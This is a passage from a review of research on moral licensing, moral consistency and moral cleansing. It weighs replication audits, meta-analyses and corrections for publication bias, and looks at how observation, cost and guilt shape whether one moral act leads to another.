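The team left one study out of the totals because its materials had changed in meaning since the original study. The other 21 gave 25 findings because the team counted conditions separately when a study had predicted licensing in one but not in another.

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Moral consistency | 4% | 20% |
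| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8 percent is two of 25 findings, one of them only marginally significant. In the significant one, people who had earned money through a platform with a social purpose reported less taxable income. The marginal one was about dishonesty. The five consistency findings were about environmental behaviour and charitable giving.

Even if the first act never affected the second, 25 tests would produce an average of 0.6 significant licensing results and 0.6 significant consistency results by chance. The one clear licensing result is therefore about what we would expect if licensing did not exist. The five consistency results are many more than chance should produce, although two came from the same paper, by Rotella and Barclay, so those two are not entirely independent evidence.

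The replications also suggest that the original studies found licensing too often, since 73 percent of the original findings showed it. Even if every original effect had been as large as reported, the median study would have had only a 58.6 percent chance of detecting it. If the effects were as small as those in the replications, the median chance falls to 11.1 percent. The likely explanation is that researchers and journals selected the results that showed licensing, or that researchers analysed their data in several ways and reported the analysis that showed it.

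The audit is less decisive about small effects, because 2.5 times a very small sample is still fairly small. If the original study had 84 participants, the median in the collection Ferguson and colleagues later assembled, the replication would have 210 and would detect an effect of 0.15 about one time in five. Most replications would then fail to detect an effect even if licensing were real in every case.

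But a universal effect of 0.15 should have produced about five licensing results among the 25, and almost certainly no consistency results. The audit found nearly the reverse. The direction of the results supports licensing only slightly. The replication leaned the same way as the original in 64 percent of cases. Chance would give 50 percent on average, and would give 64 percent or more about 11 percent of the time.

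Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that they ran every replication online and left out studies that had to happen in person, so their audit cannot show what happens when an experimenter is in the room. They also note that some materials may have aged. For example, people might read statements about race from 2011 differently a decade later. Their list of first acts includes endorsing Obama before making a hiring decision, and that endorsement no longer means what it did during the 2008 campaign. Neither of their two licensing results involved hiring or race.

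A defender of licensing could also object that some of the studies barely tested it. In one, Christians prayed before deciding whether to donate. In another, people learned that lottery money came from a state agency or from a casino. Several compared a good first act with a bad one, although the team's own definition of licensing required a neutral baseline. This objection has some force, but it also applies to the original literature, which counted such studies as evidence. Donnelly and colleagues describe the range of second acts as "concept creep" and suggest that readers who think a random draw is unfair to the field can look at the replications of the studies they find most convincing.

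The team presented these results as slides in October 2024, and no published paper seems to have followed.

### Correcting the averages

Meta-analyses had produced much more favourable results. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31. *Moral licensing: a culture-moderated meta-analysis* (Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017) found an average of 0.32 across 106 effects.

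The studies behind these averages were small. The 91 studies had 7,397 participants, an average of about 81 each, or 40 per group in a two-group design. Detecting an effect of 0.31 requires 163 per group. Blanken and colleagues also concluded that licensing studies needed many more participants, and they found that published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones.

Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch nevertheless thought their average was secure. They calculated, as Kuper and Bott recount, that it would take 4,531 unpublished studies with non-significant results to make the overall effect non-significant. The calculation assumes that the missing studies show an average effect of zero. If there is no real effect and journals publish the studies that happen to favour licensing, the unpublished studies will on average show the opposite effect, and far fewer of them could cancel the published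 results.

Kuper and Bott also found mistakes in the data. The paper on green shopping labelled standard errors as standard deviations. With about 40 people per group, a standard error is roughly one sixth of a standard deviation, so Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch recorded an effect of about 0.5 as more than 3. Both meta-analyses recorded the effects from the three flattering-words replications with the wrong sign. After fixing these errors and combining results from the same participants, Kuper and Bott had 76 effects averaging 0.27.

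They then used two methods to correct for publication bias. One, PET-PEESE, relies on the fact that published small studies tend to show larger effects when weak results go unpublished. It fits a line relating each study's effect size to its precision, then extends the line to an imaginary study with no sampling error. The effect size at that point is the corrected estimate.

For the licensing literature, the line was:

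expected effect = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error

The standard error of d is roughly the square root of 2 divided by the number of people per group, so the line implies the following averages:

| People per group | Standard error | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| No sampling error | 0 | −0.05 |

On this estimate, the whole average effect could be due to small studies. But the estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the corrected value of −0.26 to 0.16.

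The other method, a three-parameter selection model, is based on whether results are significant. It estimates the average effect, how much true effects vary between studies, and how likely a non-significant study is to appear in the literature compared with a significant one. If non-significant studies are half as likely to appear, each one in effect counts twice, to make up for those missing. This method gave a corrected effect of 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29.

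The methods disagree partly because they rely on different signs of bias. The selection model assumes that a study's chances of publication change at p = .05. But some licensing researchers had treated results slightly above that threshold as support, or had used a more lenient one-sided test. The model counts these results as published failures, so it underestimates publication bias and corrects too little. When Kuper and Bott tried more lenient thresholds, the corrected effect fell to about 0.05 or less. They ran this check only after seeing that the methods disagreed, so this explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

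Studies with several outcomes create a similar problem. A researcher may publish a study because one of two outcomes is significant, but a meta-analysis often averages the two. If the average is not significant, the model again fails to detect the selection. Kuper and Bott simulated this situation and found that the corrected effect was too high.

The line-drawing method can also mislead because it assumes there is no good reason for small studies to find larger effects. Researchers who correctly expect a large effect can reasonably use fewer people. Kuper and Bott doubted that this had happened, since nobody knew in advance which licensing effects would be large, and small studies still found larger effects after they accounted for culture and the type of control group. Even so, the method can underestimate real effects, especially when researchers have also analysed their data selectively.

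Chance alone probably cannot explain why the two methods of correcting for publication bias disagree. For North American studies, PET-PEESE gave −0.13 and the selection model gave 0.31, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. For European studies, the methods almost agreed, at 0.10 and 0.11. For all the studies combined, the two intervals overlapped between 0.06 and 0.16, a range that includes the 0.15 from Many Labs 3. Kuper and Bott concluded that the average effect is very small, and that even 0.18 may be too high.

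### A small effect or mostly false positives

Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the low replication rate could mean either that licensing is real but much weaker than the early studies reported, or that many of the original findings were false positives.

Many Labs 3 is the strongest evidence for a small effect, because it had enough participants to detect one and found one. If the effect is 0.15, a person who has just done something good will behave worse than someone from a neutral group about 54 percent of the time. That difference would be hard to notice in everyday life, and nearly all the early experiments were far too small to measure it. Their large estimates would then be exaggerations of a real effect.

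Most of the other results fit the second interpretation better. Xiao and colleagues found no licensing effect for ethnicity and the opposite effect for gender, and the audit found licensing about as often as expected by chance. If most of the findings are false positives, Many Labs 3 may have detected an effect specific to rejecting sexist statements and then judging who suits a job, rather than a general tendency for good deeds to excuse bad ones.

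Both interpretations could be correct for different experiments. But the evidence gives little support to what the first meta-analyses seemed to show, a moderate effect of about 0.3 across many kinds of good deed. Donnelly and colleagues recommend establishing one reliable demonstration of licensing before extending the idea further. Monin and Miller's first experiment is the obvious candidate, and a replication would need about 1,400 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.15.

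## When one good act leads to more and when to less

The evidence for moral consistency is older than the evidence for licensing. Much of it comes from the foot-in-the-door technique, which the psychologists Freedman and Fraser made famous in 1966. A researcher makes a small request that most people accept, then a larger one. A control group receives only the larger request. If the technique works, people who agreed to the small request accept the larger one more often than the control group does.

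When these studies involve a good cause, the small request is often for a token gesture. Participants might wear a button or ribbon for a charity before the researcher asks them to volunteer or give something. Researchers randomly choose which participants get the chance to make the gesture, so the design comes close to testing whether gestures replace more demanding action.

The usual explanation for why one good act leads to another is self-perception, meaning that people infer what they care about partly from what they have done. Someone who wears a ribbon for blood donors may conclude that she cares about blood donation, and so agree to help at a donation event. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* explains that she has to feel free to refuse the ribbon and have no reason to accept it other than goodwill. A ribbon that her manager told her to wear would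 be poor evidence of what she values. Even when these conditions are met, asking for a small act first has not led to more help in every study, including some on blood donation.

Ferguson and colleagues point out that self-perception resembles the moral credentials account. In both, people treat a good deed as evidence of their character. Under self-perception they then try to live up to that character, while under moral credentials they use it to excuse a doubtful act. The same inference can lead to opposite behaviour, so only data can show which is more common.

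### Doing less good and doing more harm

Earlier meta-analyses had included only experiments whose authors predicted licensing, which left out most of the evidence for consistency. Ferguson and colleagues included any experiment with a good first act, a suitable control group and a moral second act, whatever its authors expected. Across all 217 comparisons, with 31,242 participants, the average effect was 0.04, or almost nothing. That average is not very informative, because it combines studies that found opposite results:

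| Type of study | Comparisons | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door, with a good second act | 37 | −0.44 (consistency) |
| Other studies with a good second act | 109 | 0.03 |
| Other studies with a bad second act | 67 | 0.25 (licensing) |

An effect of −0.44 is large enough to matter in practice. If 30 percent of people would agree to the larger request on its own, about 49 percent would agree after accepting a small one.

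The licensing result is less secure. When Ferguson and colleagues corrected it for publication bias, the line-drawing method gave −0.04 and the selection model gave 0.004, so the true average may be zero. For the foot-in-the-door studies, the line-drawing method showed no sign of bias, and the selection model gave a slightly larger effect, −0.47. Ferguson and colleagues still warn that the true effect could be smaller. The foot-in-the-door studies go back to 1972, and researchers can rarely recover unpublished results that old. All the unpublished results that Ferguson's team obtained came from recent studies of other kinds.

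These results distinguish two claims that people often confuse. The first is that a good deed makes people more willing to do something bad, such as cheat, and the second is that it makes them less willing to do something good, such as volunteer. Only the second would mean that gestures replace more demanding action, and on average the evidence does not support it. In foot-in-the-door studies, where a small act came before a larger request, a good first act made people do more. In the other studies, it made almost no difference to later good acts.

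Foot-in-the-door studies do not show that gestures lead to sacrifice. In these studies, somebody asks for the larger favour, usually soon after the small one. A person who signs an open letter may never hear from the organisers again, so the studies may show the value of following up a gesture without showing much about the gesture alone. The larger favours are also modest compared with giving up a job. And participants make the gesture because a researcher asks them to, whereas someone who looks for a petition to sign may be trying to relieve unease.

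The average of 0.03 could also come from some first acts reducing later good deeds while others increase them by a similar amount. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that true effects outside the foot-in-the-door studies varied widely enough for this, with a standard deviation of about 0.27.

It is unclear why foot-in-the-door studies get different results from the others. They always move from a small request to a larger one, and they nearly always involve helping, whereas other studies might ask people to imagine an afternoon of volunteering and then give them a choice about recycling. Researchers' expectations may also have played a part. Every study in the collection from before 2001 came from the foot-in-the-door literature, and Ferguson and colleagues suggest that any licensing results from those years may have gone unpublished because they looked like anomalies. Such results would have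 been easier to publish once Monin and Miller had made licensing a respectable finding.

If licensing is stronger for bad acts, one proposed reason is that they are more tempting. Cheating brings a gain, while declining to help only saves effort, so people have more reason to look for an excuse to cheat. Ferguson and colleagues call this explanation speculative. It also fits donation experiments poorly, because participants who keep the money instead of donating it gain just as cheaters do.

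The main theories of licensing did not predict the pattern either. Fear of hypocrisy should stop moral credits from producing licensing when the second act is plainly wrong and in the same domain as the good deed. Ferguson and colleagues first treated all bad acts as plain wrongs and found the reverse. The average effect was 0.25 in the 22 comparisons where hypocrisy should have prevented licensing, and −0.03 in the 132 where credits should have produced it. They then stopped counting bad acts as plain wrongs if they had an innocent explanation, such as preferring a man for a job on a hostile building site. This left only five comparisons in the hypocrisy group, and the averages for both groups were about zero.

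The credentials account predicted the results no better. For ambiguous acts in the same domain, where it predicts licensing, the average was −0.16 under the original classification and a non-significant −0.06 under the revised one. These averages include foot-in-the-door studies, which pull them towards consistency. But Rotella and colleagues, who searched for licensing studies and rated the ambiguity of each second act on a four-point scale, also found no significant difference by ambiguity (p = .509) or by whether the two acts were in the same domain (p = .455).

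### Being watched

Rotella and colleagues proposed that licensing depends on a different condition, whether anyone is watching. Most researchers had assumed that a good deed licenses a lapse by improving a person's view of themselves, in which case licensing should occur as readily in private as in public. If it instead depends on improving other people's view of the person, it should shrink or disappear when nobody is watching.

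Their meta-analysis covered 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Two coders independently rated how closely others observed the participants:

- **No observation:** Participants were alone in a laboratory or online, or did not know that anyone was watching.
- **Some or unclear observation:** Other people were present, as in a classroom, but nobody directly watched what participants did.
- **Explicit observation:** Someone watched participants directly, or they knew that someone would see their responses, for instance because they gave their answers to the experimenter.

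The coders agreed almost completely, with a weighted kappa of 0.96 (1 is perfect agreement). They knew the hypothesis, which could have influenced their ratings, but someone else extracted the statistics, and most papers did not report effect sizes in a form the coders would have noticed. The coders had too little information to rate 36 of the 155 effects.

| Observation | Effects | Participants | Average effect (g) | Corrected for publication bias (95 percent interval) |
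|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 (−0.08 to 0.00) |
| Some or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.05) |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 (0.00 to 0.79) |

The corrected figures come from robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which combines 36 statistical models. Half assume that licensing exists and half assume that it does not, and the models also differ in their assumptions about publication bias. The method averages their estimates, giving more weight to the models that better predict the data.

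It also produces a Bayes factor, which measures how much more likely the data are if the effect exists than if it does not. When participants were explicitly observed, the Bayes factor was 9.14. Someone who initially gave licensing a 50 percent chance of existing under these conditions should now put the probability at about 90 percent. For unobserved participants, the Bayes factor was 0.11, so the data were about nine times more likely if there was no licensing.

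The article's abstract and table report an effect of −0.01 and a Bayes factor of 0.11 for the unobserved studies, but the text of its results section reports −0.02 and 0.36. Both estimates are close to zero, although a Bayes factor of 0.36 would be much weaker evidence that there is no effect.

If observation matters this much, it could explain many of the failed replications. Effects averaged 0.09 in online experiments, not significantly different from zero, compared with 0.30 in in-person experiments. The empirical audit by Donnelly and colleagues, which found so little licensing, was conducted entirely online.

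### Why a good reputation might permit a lapse

Rotella and colleagues explain the pattern through reputation. People prefer to cooperate with those known to be decent and are more willing to help them, so a good reputation is worth some effort to earn. Keeping it takes less effort, because observers judge people less harshly once they think well of them. Someone who has made a good impression can therefore do a little less without losing it.

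Two new colleagues have a chance to help organise an office charity collection. One spent the morning helping a stranger carry boxes while the rest of the team watched, and the other spent it at her desk. The first can decline without seeming selfish, but the second still has to show that she is helpful, so she has more reason to volunteer. In an experiment, where the second colleague would be in the control group, this difference would look like licensing even though it comes partly from the control group's greater need to impress.

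The account predicts only small lapses. In Rotella and colleagues' example, giving to charity won't lead anyone to steal a car, since the theft would destroy the reputation they had earned. The lapses also need not be calculated, as people might just feel more relaxed around someone who has seen them behave well.

The account's most important prediction is that the same people have to observe both acts. A new observer doesn't know about the earlier good deed, so the person would have to start again. Rotella and colleagues therefore recommend that future experiments keep the same observers for both acts.

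Researchers have varied the audience in a few experiments, with conflicting results. Monin and Miller found licensing even when a new experimenter collected the second answer, which is evidence against the reputation account, but they tested only 30 students. Ferguson and colleagues describe an experiment by Greene and Low in which licensing appeared only when the second act, a hypothetical wrong, was private. Kristofferson and colleagues, who studied token support for charity, found licensing only when both acts were public.

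Ferguson and colleagues also compared studies that tried to make the two acts seem to have separate audiences, which averaged −0.09, with studies that did not, which averaged 0.04. The reputation account predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference was not significant and only 28 comparisons had separate audiences.

Foot-in-the-door studies present a further difficulty. Many involve a direct request from another person, as when someone asks for directions and then for a larger favour. The participants are observed, yet they do more good afterwards, not less. Perhaps refusing a direct request damages a reputation more than quietly giving less to charity does. If so, observation can lead to either licensing or consistency, and something else must determine which. Rotella and colleagues did not include "foot-in-the-door" among their search terms, so their averages do not settle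 this.

### How strong the observation result is

The result for explicit observation rests on 11 effects and 546 people, or about 50 people per effect. In a two-group experiment, that would be about 25 people per group, and small published studies tend to overestimate effects. The unobserved effects came from much larger samples, averaging about 219 people.

The line that Kuper and Bott fitted to the licensing literature gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It estimates the average effect that studies of a given size would report even if licensing did not exist:

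| Observation | Average participants per effect | Expected from sample size alone | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 219 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Some or unclear | 83 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Explicit | 50 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

Sample size could therefore account for most of the difference between no observation and some observation, and for about half of the average effect under explicit observation. The calculation is crude, because sample sizes vary widely within each group and Kuper and Bott used a somewhat different set of studies. But it agrees with the corrected estimates, in which an effect remains only under explicit observation.

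Even there, the size of the effect is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.79. The lower end is zero because the models with no effect still have about a 10 percent probability. When Rotella and colleagues reran the analysis with six other sets of starting assumptions, the estimates ranged from 0.22 to 0.47, all below the main estimate of 0.51. Five of the six analyses supported licensing, but the other slightly favoured no effect, with a Bayes factor of 0.73.

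The comparison is also correlational, because random assignment determined which participants did a good deed but not which experiments had an observer. Experiments in which people answer a researcher in person may differ from online surveys in their tasks, participants and dates. Rotella and colleagues found that explicit observation still predicted larger effects after they accounted for publication status and whether the study was online (p = .008). However, they did not include sample size in that analysis, and 11 effects are too few to rule out many other explanations.

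An experiment could test this idea by randomly assigning whether people do a good deed and whether someone observes them. When Rotella and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of only one study that had manipulated reputation in this way, and its sample was too small. For now, observation is a promising explanation for some of the disagreement between studies, but the evidence for it is weaker than a large replication would provide.

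If the explanation is right, public gestures are most likely to license a lapse, and the lapse would happen mainly in front of people who saw the gesture. Signing a published letter would then be riskier than donating privately. But people who act publicly may also face more pressure to live up to what they have said, and a meta-analysis of short experiments cannot show which effect would last longer.

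### The cost of the first act

Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012) argued in *Paying to Be Nice* that whether one good act leads to more depends on the cost of the first. People who give up money for a cause learn that they are the sort of person who makes sacrifices, and then behave accordingly. A free gesture is weak evidence of what sort of person they are, so it gives them little reason to keep doing good and may even license them to do less.

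They tested this in a laboratory experiment and a large field experiment, and reported that both supported it. According to *Altruism begets altruism*, in one of these experiments they randomly assigned some people to make a costly donation, and those people were more likely to behave honestly afterwards.

Of the proposed conditions, this one is the most relevant to token gestures, which by definition require little sacrifice. If Gneezy and colleagues are right, the gestures that require the least sacrifice are the most likely to replace something better.

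The foot-in-the-door studies complicate that conclusion, because their first acts are deliberately small and people still do more afterwards. Larger first requests do tend to produce more consistency in these studies, according to earlier work that Ferguson and colleagues cite. A more demanding first act may therefore strengthen consistency, but an easy one might just encourage further action less, rather than produce licensing.

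Ferguson and colleagues tested the role of cost indirectly, by comparing first acts that people performed with ones they recalled or considered hypothetically. On average, performed acts led to consistency (−0.16), hypothetical acts led to licensing (0.17), and recalled acts had no effect. These differences may not reflect cost, because performed acts were common in foot-in-the-door studies, which find consistency anyway. The gap between performed and hypothetical acts was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for that overlap and for other differences between the studies.

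The test is also a poor measure of how much people gave up. Signing a petition counts as a performed act although it takes a few seconds, while a recalled act may have been a considerable sacrifice. Rotella and colleagues found about as much licensing after performed acts (0.26) as after imagined ones (0.24). Neither meta-analysis measured the size of the sacrifice, so both leave the original claim largely untested.

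### Concrete memories and abstract ones

Conway and Peetz (2012) suggested that the effect of a good deed depends on how people think about it. Someone who remembers the details of helping a neighbour last week may feel they have done their share, while someone who thinks of themselves generally as a helpful person has an ideal to live up to.

Researchers asked participants to recall good or bad behaviour from either the recent or the distant past, on the theory that people remember distant events more abstractly. Recalling recent good deeds led to licensing, while recalling distant ones led to consistency. The researchers reported a similar difference between thinking about concrete actions and thinking about abstract traits.

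The result for recent deeds has not held up well. Rotella and Barclay's recall task asked about the past month, which should have produced licensing, but their result pointed to consistency. They did not ask about the distant past, so abstraction could still have an effect, but their result removes the recent half of the contrast between recent and distant deeds.

Studies in which people write about their own traits support this explanation no better. Writing that one is fair and kind is about as abstract as a first act can be, so it should lead to consistency. Sachdeva and colleagues found licensing after this task, but the later replications found no significant effect. Ferguson and colleagues describe another experiment with the task, by Aquino and colleagues (2009), in which people behaved more generously than a neutral group. If the same task can produce all three results, abstraction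 cannot be the only thing that matters, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Progress and commitment

Susewind and Hoelzl (2014) similarly distinguished progress from commitment. Suppose someone has cycled to work all month to reduce pollution. If she thinks about how much pollution she has prevented, she may feel entitled to drive for a while. If she thinks about why she started cycling, she is reminded that she cares about the environment, which gives her a reason to continue.

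Their experiments led people to see past moral behaviour in one of these two ways. People showed licensing when they focused on their progress towards a moral goal, and consistency when they focused on their commitment to it. For campaigners, this suggests that the same petition could have opposite effects depending on whether they thank people for what they have achieved or remind them of what they believe in.

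In a 2015 review, Effron and Conway combined this idea with those about cost and abstraction. They argued that a good deed leads to consistency when it makes people think of morality as part of who they are, and to licensing when they think only about the deed. Doing something costly, remembering a good deed in abstract terms and feeling committed would all draw attention to identity.

Ferguson and colleagues tested the combined account by sorting first acts by whether they focused on identity or behaviour. The averages were in the predicted directions (−0.06 for identity and 0.04 for behaviour), but both were close to zero and the difference was not significant. Most of the behaviour group had not been told how to think, so some may have been thinking about their identity anyway. Ferguson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the nine cases in which researchers had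 told participants to focus on consequences or progress, and again found no significant difference (p = .621).

Nine comparisons are too few to reject the idea. The larger problem is that a proper test can require thousands of people. Suppose that a good deed produces a licensing effect of 0.15 when people focus on progress and an equally strong consistency effect when they focus on commitment. An experiment with four groups would need about 1,400 people in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that reversal, as many as it would need to detect the licensing effect alone. If a focus on commitment only removed the licensing effect, the experiment would need about 5,600.

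Small samples may also explain why *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* found no support for any of the theoretical conditions it tested.

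## Guilt, confession and moral cleansing

Moral cleansing theory predicts that people who have done something bad will try to make up for it, and researchers usually attribute this to guilt. People who distrust public confessions also claim that whatever relieves guilt removes the motive to repair the harm. This second claim doesn't follow from the first, so it needs its own evidence.

Suppose a man backs his car into a neighbour's fence and drives off. Guilt may lead him to go back and mend it, as the first claim predicts. If he tells his sister what he did and feels better, he loses whatever part of his motive came from guilt. But he may also want to keep the neighbour's dog off the road, or expect the neighbour to find out who did it. Those reasons remain after he talks to his sister, so relief would stop him from mending the fence only if guilt had been most of his motive.

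Expressing guilt, relieving it and acting on it are different things. A man who feels guilty about a broken fence could tell his sister and feel worse, because talking about it keeps the fence on his mind. He could feel better without telling anyone, because a month has passed, or mend the fence and never mention it. The worry about confession assumes that expressing guilt relieves it and that relief then leads people to do less, and either assumption could be wrong.

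### Whether guilt leads to repair

Many of the early experiments made participants believe they had hurt someone and then asked them for help. In the best known, published by the psychologists Carlsmith and Gross in 1969, participants acted as teachers and gave a learner what they thought were painful electric shocks for mistakes. They were then asked to make phone calls for a campaign to save redwood trees, which would not help the learner. They were more likely to volunteer than people who did not think they had harmed anyone, as Ferguson and colleagues recount.

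Other researchers arranged for participants to spill a student's index cards, break laboratory equipment or lie about having seen a test, and usually found that the participants became more helpful. They did not simply become more obedient. In *Effects of positive and negative requests on compliance following transgression* (1974), people who had done something wrong complied most when the request was socially desirable, and no more than anyone else when it was negative.

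It is less clear that guilt was the reason. In a psychology master's thesis, *Ameliorative helping and the transgression-compliance phenomenon*, Chilenski (1978) reviewed 19 of these experiments and considered only two reasonably exact tests of the guilt explanation. Neither measured whether participants felt guilty. In a 1964 experiment that did measure guilt, people who had given shocks rated theirs below the neutral point of the scale on average, perhaps because the experimenter had told them to give the shocks.

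People who feel bad are not always more willing to help. The psychologist Noel led participants to give another person false and insulting feedback about an interview. The participants said they felt bad and had harmed the person, but they were no more willing than others to make phone calls for an anti-pollution campaign. The calls were much like those in the redwoods experiment. Chilenski sees one difference: in that experiment, the people who gave shocks were helping their own victim by making the calls, whereas Noel's request came from someone unconnected with the victim or the experimenter.

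Chilenski suspected that people mainly want to undo the particular harm they have done. In his experiment, 44 students took dimes from another person's pay when that person failed to solve anagrams. Afterwards, either the same person or a stranger who had lost money in the same way asked for help in earning it back. Students helped more when the help would undo their own harm, and neither their guilt nor their sense of responsibility affected how much they helped. With 11 students in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed an effect of guilt unless it was very large.

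People who help in order to feel better have no reason to continue once they do, but those who want to undo the damage still have a reason to help after confessing, because the damage is still there.

Many of these experiments also measured promises. Only six of those in Chilenski's review recorded what people actually did. He cites another experiment, from 1976, in which having lied made no difference to how many of the volunteers later turned up.

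### The average effect and its corrections

The largest summary of this evidence is the second of the two meta-analyses by Ferguson and colleagues. It combines 132 comparisons between a bad first act and a neutral control, with 14,443 participants. On average, people behaved better after a bad act, but only when the behavior measured was a good deed such as volunteering or donating.

| Second act | Comparisons | Reported average (g) | Corrected by line-drawing (95 percent interval) | Corrected by selection model (95 percent interval) |
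|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 113 | 0.27 | −0.01 (−0.23 to 0.21) | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Bad | 18 | −0.02 | Not calculated | Not calculated |
| All | 132 | 0.23 | −0.08 (−0.29 to 0.14) | 0.10 (−0.02 to 0.22) |

The corrections for publication bias use the same two methods as those for licensing, and they reduce the effect to roughly zero or to less than half its reported size. The line-drawing method, PET-PEESE, gives a sense of why. For studies with a good second act, the fitted line was:

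expected effect = −0.01 + 1.10 × standard error

The median study had 72 participants, or 36 per group, which gives a standard error of about 0.24. For studies of that size, the line predicts an average effect of about 0.25 even if cleansing has no real effect, which is nearly all of the reported 0.27.

As with licensing, Ferguson and colleagues treat the corrected values only as a warning, since both methods can correct too much when studies are small and their results vary widely, as these did. But the collection contained only five unpublished results, too few to do much to offset selective publication. If the true effect were 0.27, a study of the median size would detect it only about one time in five. The cleansing effect may well be real, but 0.27 is best read as an upper limit on its size.

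Guilt is not the only possible explanation for the average either. The collection includes "door-in-the-face" experiments, in which a researcher makes a request so large that people refuse it, then makes a smaller one. Refusing the first request counts as the bad act. People may accept the second because they feel guilty about refusing, or because the researcher has made a concession and they feel they should make one in return. Ferguson and colleagues could not separate guilt from moral credits, because that would require studies that measure guilt and test whether it accounts for the later help.

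According to the idea of moral credits, a worse act should lead to more repair because it leaves a larger debt. People generally judge doing harm more severely than failing to help, but the average effect was 0.25 after people had done harm and 0.27 after they had failed to help. Effects were somewhat larger when the second act was hypothetical (0.30) than when it was real (0.16), although chance could explain that difference.

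On average, people did not cheat less after doing something wrong, though they should have if guilt made them more careful. This finding rests on only 18 comparisons, and one of two statistical models found no reliable difference between the results for good and bad second acts. If the pattern holds, people who feel guilty may do an extra good deed without giving up any bad ones.

### Whether expressing concern relieves guilt

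People can express moral concern through anger at others as well as through confession. In *A cleansing fire*, Rothschild and Keefer (2017) proposed that people sometimes express outrage at a wrongdoer because it eases their own guilt. This relief doesn't require them to admit or repair anything.

In one of their experiments, 267 American participants read an article blaming climate change on either American or Chinese consumers. They then rated how guilty, regretful and apologetic they felt about their own effect on the environment, and how angry they were at multinational oil corporations. Some answered the guilt questions first, and the others answered the anger questions first, which let them express outrage before reporting their guilt.

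| Article blamed | Guilt before expressing outrage (1 to 7) | Guilt after expressing outrage |
|---|---|---|
| American consumers | 4.57 | 3.94 |
| Chinese consumers | 4.03 | 4.46 |

Among people who read that Americans were to blame, guilt was 0.63 points (about 0.4 standard deviations) lower in the group that had already expressed outrage (p = .01). People who read that Americans were to blame were also angrier at the oil companies than those who read that the Chinese were (5.09 compared with 4.53), although neither article mentioned corporations.

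The bottom row of the table makes the result harder to interpret. If outrage relieves guilt, blamed readers should end up feeling about as guilty as the others, but they felt significantly less guilty (p = .04). This happened partly because guilt was higher after outrage among people who read about Chinese consumers, a difference that may be due to chance (p = .10). Outrage had no overall effect on guilt across the two articles. Rothschild and Keefer also point out that people who answered the guilt questions second had more time to calm down.

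In their next experiment, with 246 people, they addressed the timing problem by giving the comparison group an unrelated questionnaire of the same length. They report that expressing outrage restored people's view of their own moral character after they had read that their country was to blame. In another experiment, affirming people's morality in an unrelated way weakened the link between guilt and outrage, as one would expect if outrage had been serving the same purpose.

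These studies measured feelings, opinions about punishment and people's ratings of themselves. The climate experiment did not measure whether people who had vented at oil companies then did less about their own consumption. Anger can also be a motive in its own right. In a survey of 234 people about sweatshops, those who were more outraged gave much stronger support to punishing the corporations (r = .76). Supporting punishment on a survey takes little effort, but the result suggests that outraged people still want something done.

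Not all outrage comes from guilt. In *Righteous or Self-Righteous Anger*, Rothschild and Keefer (2018) found that guilt predicted outrage more strongly among people who are less sensitive to injustices done to others. Affirming their own morality reduced outrage only in this group. People who care a great deal about injustice seem to be angry about the injustice itself, and someone who hears only the angry statement can't tell which kind of person made it.

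Confession may bring less relief than people assume. Fakir (2026), in *Does Certainty of Divine Forgiveness Predict the Distinct Psychological Effects*, a master's thesis at Wake Forest University, compared Catholic confession with private prayer and a control activity. The 89 participants did each for a week, in varying order. They felt more negative emotion during confession than during prayer or the control activity. They reported relief from guilt and shame after both confession and prayer, so the relief did not depend on telling anyone.

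### Whether relief reduces repair

Researchers can test the second link by making people feel better after they have done something wrong and seeing whether they help less. McMillen and Austin did roughly this in *Effect of positive feedback on compliance following transgression*. They varied whether participants had done something wrong, whether they then received positive feedback, and whether the researchers raised their self-esteem before asking for help. Participants who had done wrong complied less with the request if they had received positive feedback. This is direct evidence for the second link, although praise may do more than reduce guilt, and nobody had to confess to receive it.

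Time may also relieve guilt. In *Conscience accounting*, Madarász, Gneezy and Imas (2012) developed a mathematical model in which breaking a moral rule causes guilt that then fades, so people are more willing to give soon afterwards than later. Suppose a man has just told a lie and would pay up to $4 to feel better about it, and that this amount halves every hour. He would give $3 to a charity that asked straight away, but he would refuse if it asked an hour later, when relief is worth only $2 to him.

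Two experiments tested the model by having people make an ethical decision and later choose whether to donate to charity. Those who had chosen unethically were more likely to donate than those who had not, especially when the opportunity came soon afterwards. People decided for themselves whether to behave badly, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Dishonest choices in such experiments usually pay, which leaves people with more to give away. On the other hand, dishonest people might be less generous in general, which would make the result more impressive.

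The comparison between early and late requests is more useful here because it shows how the same kind of person responds as time passes after the wrongdoing. Madarász and colleagues attribute the drop to fading guilt, but people might also come to think of the money as theirs, or stop thinking about the decision at all.

If guilt does fade this quickly, confession can replace repair only within a short period. Suppose a man damages a fence, tells his sister that evening and never mends it. Talking may have relieved the guilt that would have made him act, but that guilt might have faded by the weekend anyway, so the confession made a difference only if he would otherwise have mended the fence before then.

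*Conscience Accounting*, the 2014 published version of this work, adds that people behaved more unethically when they knew they could donate afterwards. Expecting relief from guilt may therefore encourage the wrongdoing itself. Here, people relieved their guilt by making a real donation, so the charity gained something. If a few words of regret worked just as well, people would do the additional harm and nobody would receive anything in return.

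### Washing one's hands

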